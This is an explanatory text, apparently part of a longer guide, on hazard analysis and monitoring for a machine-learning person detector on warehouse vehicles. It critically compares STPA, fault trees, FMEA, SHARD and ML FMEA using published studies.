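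AIST distinguishes four things that a team can monitor: the model's accuracy, the results that matter to the business or its users, the model's outputs and its inputs. Accuracy is the most direct measure, but it requires correct answers to compare the outputs with. In the warehouse, some of these answers come from a log, required by the STPA, of people whom the scanner found and the detector missed. The log omits the most dangerous misses, because when a load blocks both sensors, neither reports anybody. Somebody therefore also has to check a sample of camera recordings from the dim aisles.

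Input monitoring does not require knowing the correct answers. Software can raise an alarm when recent pictures differ too much from the training data or when the detector's confidence scores fall. The alarm shows that something has changed, but not whether more people are in danger. Sensors also need monitoring. Japan AISI's 2026 guidebook lists faults to manage in operation, including slow drift, values that stop changing, badly placed sensors and disagreement between sensors that should measure the same thing. Knocking the camera out of line while cleaning it could cause several of the detector's errors at once.

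Little has been published about experience with monitoring over a system's life. Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which checks a component against its requirements while it runs, from offline monitoring, which checks whether the requirements still suit the setting. Their online example is an aircraft-taxiing framework that defines indicators and recovery actions. Their offline example is a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer, now in clinical trials and clinical use. Deployment revealed hazardous conditions that the design stages had missed, such as a correct diagnosis accompanied by a map that marked too little of the diseased tissue. A monitor that checked only the diagnosis would not have detected this error. Paterson and colleagues list the design of monitoring mechanisms as an open question.

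### Recalculating after the racks move

Suppose the warehouse rearranges its racks, and more tall loads now stand in the dim aisles. In the next sample, the rare condition makes up 6% of encounters instead of 2%. The detector, the scanner and all the other rates are unchanged.

| Combination of events | Collisions per hour at 2% | Collisions per hour at 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Miss in ordinary conditions, and the scanner fails independently | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
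| Miss in the dim, partly hidden condition, and the scanner fails independently | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Miss in the dim, partly hidden condition, and the load blocks the scanner | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Total | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The collision rate roughly triples. A vehicle running continuously would have a collision about every nine months instead of about every two years. If the developers repeated their original tests, they would get the same results, because neither the model nor the test set has changed.

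The calculation also gives the team a new requirement. To restore the old collision rate by improving the detector alone, the developers would have to cut its misses in this condition from 5% to about 1.7%, and they would need 179 staged encounters without a miss to support that claim. Moving the tall loads back to the bright aisles would also restore the old rate, by the end of the day.

As with a move to another site, the recalculation is valid only if "dim" and "partly hidden" still mean what they meant in the tests. If they don't, the team has to stage new encounters before recalculating.

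### Testing an update before release

If the developers retrain the detector offline, AIST's basic requirement at AISL 0.2 is to repeat the tests with the datasets from the original development. At AISL 1, AIST also requires tests with data from operation and with test sets that the team renews regularly. Renewal matters because developers who adjust each version until it passes the same tests gradually fit the model to those tests.

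Even within one condition, the two versions need to be compared person by person, because a lower total can include new misses. Suppose the old version missed 15 of 300 staged people in the dim, partly hidden condition and the new one misses 12. The new version could have corrected 13 of the old misses and added 10 of its own. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 10 would occur about two times in three, so the result is no evidence of an improvement. The ten new misses are worth studying one by one. If eight of them show people in dark coats, the retraining has probably weakened the detector for that group.

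Retraining can make a model get cases wrong that it used to get right, so AIST says the team should decide before the update how to handle them. The warehouse team could reject any version that exceeds the permitted miss rate in a named combination, or that fails to detect a person in a recorded near miss that the old version handled correctly.

These comparisons are possible only if the team still has the old data. AIST recommends keeping everything used for training, but pictures of workers raise privacy questions, and deleting them under a deletion rule may remove the evidence the safety case depends on. The team should decide what to keep before the first picture is due for deletion.

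The tests must also run on the vehicle's own computer. In the example by Paterson and colleagues, engineers compress the model to fit a small device. The compressed model's parameters are less precise, which may weaken its performance, so the engineers repeat the verification tests on that device.

Some systems learn during operation, so each new version takes effect before anyone tests it. For these systems, AIST suggests using conventional software to limit the range of outputs, or returning the system to an earlier state when its performance falls. A person detector has little need to learn during operation, because its developers can retrain it offline and test it before the new version is used.

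### When to reopen the hazard analysis

A new number in an existing tree calls for a new calculation. The hazard analysis itself needs reopening when the tree or the control structure no longer describes the system. In the warehouse, this would happen if:

- the operator changes who controls the vehicle or how, for example by giving the supervisor more vehicles or a new override
- the vehicle gets a different sensor, a higher speed limit or another kind of load
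- new people or machines share the aisles, such as visitors' children or cleaning robots
- an accident, near miss or monitoring alarm has a cause that matches no entry in the analysis.

The last of these is the easiest to overlook, because the thresholds cover only what the team has already thought of. Suppose a recording shows a worker riding on the back of the vehicle. The forward-facing detector has missed nobody, and every measurement in the monitoring table is within its limit. But a sudden stop to protect people in the lane could throw the rider off. The team has to add this hazard to the STPA before it can decide what data or tests, if any, would help.

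## How well do these methods find the risks that matter?

The warehouse team used both STPA and a fault tree but missed the hazard of the worker riding on the back of the vehicle. People who recommend these methods often treat three claims as one: that analysts who use a method find more hazards, that they find the most important ones, and that the systems they analyse have fewer accidents. Researchers have tested the first claim in small studies, which also contain some evidence on the second but do not test the third.

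A long list of hazards can still leave out most of the risk. In the illustrative fault tree, three combinations of events led to a collision once the tree included the possibility of a load blocking the scanner. An analyst who missed that combination and found only the other two would have accounted for less than 2% of the collision rate.

### An experiment with 21 students

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared fault trees, STPA and FMEA, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail. The participants were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, in three groups of seven. Each group used every method once, on a different system each time: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes, and a system that warns pilots of other aircraft. This design prevents one unusually good group from skewing the results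 towards a single method. For each task, the group had two hours of training and then two hours to write safety requirements for the software.

| Average of three group reports | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

The differences in effectiveness between the three methods were statistically significant, and STPA took significantly longer than the other two. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call fault trees and FMEA more efficient because they measure efficiency by time alone. But the STPA groups produced a share of the requirements per minute about 45% larger than the fault tree groups did. They also used nearly the whole two hours, so they might have found more without the limit.

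The first row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call this share "recall", which normally means the proportion of all existing items that a search finds. Nobody had a full list of the requirements, so they divided each method's count by the total from all three methods. The three averages add up to exactly 100%, which can happen only if no two methods produced the same requirement or if the total counted shared requirements more than once. The second explanation is more likely, and in that case the figure measures the relative length of each group's list, so a group could raise its score by splitting one requirement into two.

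The second row may favour STPA for a different reason. The researchers sorted the requirements into types using a NASA guidebook and a classification of control flaws by Leveson, who also developed STPA. STPA is built around control flaws, so it has an advantage when the categories include them.

Each group also wrote one joint report per task, so the comparison of effectiveness rests on nine reports, three for each method, rather than on 21 individual students. The students rated their experience of safety analysis as low, and experts might do relatively better with a method that takes longer to learn. Experiments with professionals are possible. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner cite one on two kinds of fault tree, which others ran with seven doctoral researchers and repeated with eleven experts from industry.

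Fault trees were also at a disadvantage in this task because an analyst needs a known hazard or accident to start one. The experiment measured how many software requirements people derived in two hours, but not how well they ranked causes or calculated accident rates.

### Two analysts and one braking system

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, had one person apply each method to the same system. It warns a car's driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not react. The STPA analyst listed 22 hazards and the FMEA analyst 21. Sulaman and colleagues count 13 hazards in common, but two broad hazards on the STPA list each match two narrower ones on the FMEA list. With each match counted once, there are 30 distinct hazards:

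| Who found the hazard | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both analysts | 11 | The object detector fails; the engine's torque does not fall. |
| STPA analyst only | 11 | The car brakes without need after a false signal. |
| FMEA analyst only | 8 | Control does not pass from the automatic brake to the driver. |

The severity ratings give some evidence on whether the analysts found the hazards that matter. Each analyst missed several hazards that the other put in the worst class. The STPA analyst rated as catastrophic seven of the 11 hazards that only he found, and the FMEA analyst gave the highest severity score to five of the eight that only he found. Two of those five hazards, which the STPA analyst missed, concern the switch between automatic and manual braking, although the coordination of people and automation is supposed to be a strength of STPA.

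FMEA also has a step that STPA lacks, in which the analyst ranks hazards by multiplying scores for severity, probability and detectability. But as Sulaman and colleagues describe their detectability scale, a cause that existing checks would almost certainly catch gets the highest score, which wrongly moves it up the ranking. Their severity scores are therefore a better guide than the combined scores.

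Neither analyst found a hazard that the researchers classified as human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves too little human input. However, the system depends on the driver noticing and believing a warning, and repeated false alarms can weaken that belief, as in the warehouse supervisor example.

The study cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of experience in industry, while the STPA analyst had five years in safety research. Two people using the same method might also have produced different lists. Sulaman and colleagues cite earlier work in which risk analysis is described as subjective and different analysts are expected to reach different results from the same information. The STPA analyst also made the first comparison of the two lists, and the FMEA analyst then reviewed it and added one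 match.

### How many hazards did both analysts miss?

The overlap between the lists allows a rough estimate, by a method that biologists use to count animals. The FMEA analyst found 11 of the 22 hazards on the STPA list, or half. If he also found half of all the hazards that exist, his 19 distinct hazards imply a total of

19 × 22 / 11 = 38

The two analysts found 30 between them, so about eight would remain undiscovered.

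This estimate assumes that the analysts worked independently and that every hazard was equally easy to find. The true total is higher if both analysts found the obvious hazards and missed the obscure ones, and lower if their methods led them to different hazards. The estimate is therefore too unreliable to report as a result, but a team can use the same check on its own work. Two people analyse the system separately and then compare notes, and a small overlap is a reason to keep looking.

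No experiment can remove this uncertainty for a system in what the National Academies call an "open world", a setting where the system will meet new kinds of objects and situations even within its design limits. A list of hazards for the warehouse could be complete in June and incomplete in December, when somebody brings in a new kind of trolley.

### A robot for breast screening

The students and the two analysts did not consider how any component had been trained. More recently, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, analysed MammoBot, a prototype robot for patients who lack the upper-body strength to hold the positions that a breast X-ray requires. Staff cannot hold the patient because of the radiation, so two robot arms do it, guided by force sensors and by thermal images from which the system estimates the patient's posture.

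The researchers first worked with radiographers, engineers and a spinal injuries charity to draw the procedure as a sequence of eight stages. They then applied SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), a method related to HAZOP, to the steps and decisions in the diagram. SHARD has five guidewords: omission, commission, early, late and value. For example, "early" prompts analysts to ask what happens if the arms move before the system has confirmed the patient's posture.

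The researchers used STPA only for the actions of the radiographer and the patient. For instance, the radiographer might accept a posture before it is stable, or the patient might move away before the arms have returned to a safe position. They kept the roles separate because a radiographer who approaches too early needs a clearer display, while a patient in discomfort needs an easy way to interrupt.

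The findings changed all 19 of the original requirements and added eight:

| | From SHARD only | From STPA only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requirements tightened | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| New requirements | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Example of a new requirement | No single action by a user may start the arms or the X-ray. | The system must show when an automatic decision is still provisional. | The X-ray stays locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, and patient and radiographer have both agreed. |

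SHARD contributed to more requirements than STPA, but this does not make it the stronger method, because the researchers applied STPA only to human actions. They also conclude that many hazards came from bad timing and misunderstandings, without any component failing. This result is partly due to how they searched, since two of SHARD's five guidewords are about timing, and STPA limited to human actions can only identify unsafe actions by people.

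Stefanakos and colleagues believe that either method alone would probably have missed some hazards, but they did not test this by applying an unrestricted STPA to the whole system. The study shows that analysts can turn findings from two methods into specific design rules while the design is still easy to change. It does not show whether the rules work. The researchers based the analysis on a model of the procedure and on expert judgement, and they present the requirements as material for later tests, not as proof of safety.

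Several of the 27 requirements limit what the robot may do when the patient's posture is uncertain, but none sets a condition on training data. If a learned model estimated the posture, its developers would still have to work out which bodies, wheelchairs and postures the data must include.

### Examining the training process step by step

*The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, treats the development of a model as a production process, like the assembly of a car. Manufacturers already use process FMEA to identify how each step in a factory could go wrong. The paper divides machine learning into 11 steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release, and provides a template that lists typical failures and remedies for each step.

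In one failure listed in the template, a team collects data so slowly that the seasons have changed by the time it trains the model. In the warehouse, a detector trained on summer clothing would be released in winter. The suggested remedy is to specify in the data request when and where to collect the pictures. In another failure, the clocks of several sensors disagree, so a camera picture and a laser measurement that appear simultaneous were taken at different moments. An analyst who drew only the vehicle's control structure could easily miss both failures.

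As in an ordinary FMEA, the analyst multiplies scores to set priorities. The template also lets a machine learning team and its safety engineers work from the same document.

*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, April 2026) reports on applications to self-driving vehicles and humanoid robots. It adds two steps to the original 11, and the gaps they fill show that a ready-made template helps a team only with the failures its developers thought of. The new "Step Zero" covers defining the problem and analysing the hazards of the whole system. Without it, a team could control every step of training and still build a detector whose errors matter in ways that nobody had considered. The other new step covers creating the correct answers or reward signals from which the model learns. The first version had no separate step for labelling, although wrong labels can teach a detector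 to ignore people.

Because the traditional scoring criteria proved ambiguous, the 2026 paper also replaces them with versions for machine learning. It links the results to the requirements of several standards, including ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448.

Schmitt and colleagues are assessing their own work when they call the method proven. Five of the first paper's six authors worked at Torc Robotics, a developer of self-driving trucks. The contributions they list in 2026 do not include a comparison with another method or a count of the failures their method prevented. Their reports are good evidence that engineers can apply the method in several industries, but weak evidence that it finds more than a competent team would find without it.

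### What users say about the methods

The Stuttgart students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. They rated STPA as significantly more applicable to software than FMEA. When asked whether the notation was easy to draw, they most often answered "strongly agree" for fault trees and FMEA, but "neutral" for STPA.

The analyst who applied FMEA to the braking system found it hard to assign the risk scores. The analyst who used STPA found it hard to identify the causes, because there were so many, and to design countermeasures, for which he found no explicit support in the method. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that STPA does not demand much experience, but only one person used it in their study, and he had already published an STPA of the same system.

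Machine learning teams have a different obstacle. Schmitt and colleagues note in their first paper that experts usually know the remedies in the template, but apply them when a model performs poorly, without searching systematically for failures. This fits Hong and colleagues' earlier observation that practitioners seldom look for hazards before harm occurs. If these accounts are right, an analysis would help mainly by making the team act earlier. Schmitt and colleagues also chose process FMEA because safety engineers in many industries can already read one. That familiarity may matter more to a company than a small difference in the number of hazards found.

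### Do fewer accidents follow?

To show that a method reduces accidents, researchers would have to track many systems in use. Suppose that warehouse vehicles have one serious accident per 100 vehicle-years, and that a better hazard analysis halves this rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 4,600 vehicle-years in each group. They would expect about 46 accidents in the group without the better analysis and 23 in the group with it.

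Even that would not be enough if all the vehicles in a group shared one design, because an analysis affects a whole product line at once. The researchers would need many separately designed vehicles, and they would have to assign the methods at random. Companies that choose a demanding analysis probably also train their staff better and repair their scanners sooner, so a simple comparison would mix the effects of these practices with the effect of the method.

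A more practical measure is whether an analysis changes the design. The mammography study provides some evidence of this, since its tables link each changed or added requirement to SHARD, STPA or both. Researchers could also test the old and new designs with the same staged errors. In the warehouse, they could check whether a hurried supervisor can still drive the vehicle into a dummy after an override. This would test whether the change blocks a known path to an accident, though it would not measure accidents themselves.

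### What each method is for

None of these comparisons includes SIL assessment, which is reasonable. It has a different purpose from the other two methods, so counting hazards would be a poor way to evaluate it.

| | SIL assessment | Fault tree analysis | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | How dependable must each safety function be? | Which combinations of causes lead to this event, and how often? | How could control of the system become unsafe, even if nothing fails? |
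| Input needed | A list of hazards, their severity and frequency, and the tolerable risk | One well-defined event and a description of the design; rates if the team wants numbers | Unacceptable losses and a diagram of who controls what |
| Output | A required level for each safety function | Minimal cut sets, and a probability or rate if data exist | Unsafe control actions, loss scenarios and safety constraints |
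| Typical blind spot | Hazards missing from the list, and whether a learned component performs as required | Accidents in which every part works as designed, and wrong human actions | How often a scenario occurs, and controls missing from the diagram |

The three methods also cannot show what evidence a model has learned to use. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. An analyst can write "the model uses the wrong evidence" in any of the three analyses, but cannot discover from a diagram that the evidence is snow. Developers have to test for it, for example with pictures of dogs in snow. If the warehouse detector has learned to recognise reflective vests instead of people, a test with workers in ordinary coats will reveal this sooner than another analysis workshop.

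### Replace fault trees or combine them?

Some engineers would use STPA instead of fault trees, while others want both. The argument for replacement is that a broken part is one possible reason for an unsafe command, so a thorough STPA should cover the failures in a fault tree as well as accidents without any failure. Stefanakos and colleagues report that many people regard STPA as a superset of the older methods for this reason. If they are right, a fault tree would take time and add little. It could even mislead, because events with known failure rates are easier to include in a calculation than a supervisor's loss of trust in an alarm.

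Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with a standard aviation process on an aircraft's wheel brakes in 2014. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's summary reports that STPA identified hazards the standard process had omitted, especially those involving software, people and operations. This too is an assessment of a method by its own supporters. The student experiment also supports STPA and is more independent, although longer lists scored higher on its measure.

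The superset argument is flawed because an analyst with limited time may not write down everything a method allows them to find. STPA allows an analyst to find that control of the brakes fails to pass back to the driver, but the analyst who used it in the study by Sulaman and colleagues did not find this. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that FMEA and STPA complemented each other. This supports using a second method, but it is not direct evidence for fault trees, which they did not test. It also doesn't show whether the second method or the second person made the difference. A better experiment would have two analysts use each method, then compare how much the findings overlap between analysts using the same method and between analysts using different methods.

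The best argument for keeping fault trees is that they help rank causes, more than that they help find them. The warehouse team learned from STPA that an override alone could lead to a collision, and from the fault tree that nearly all of the calculated risk from missed detections came from loads that block the scanner. An STPA could also have listed the blocked scanner, but only as one of hundreds of scenarios, without showing that it mattered about a hundred times as much as an ordinary miss combined with a random scanner failure. An STPA also cannot show that a safety function meets its SIL.

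The case for combining the methods is therefore strong for the loaded vehicle, because its protective stop has a numerical target. The case is less clear for a system with no such target and few usable failure rates, such as the hiking application that Hong and colleagues analysed. A team analysing that kind of system might gain more from a second STPA by somebody who has not seen the first than from a fault tree that relies on guessed failure rates.
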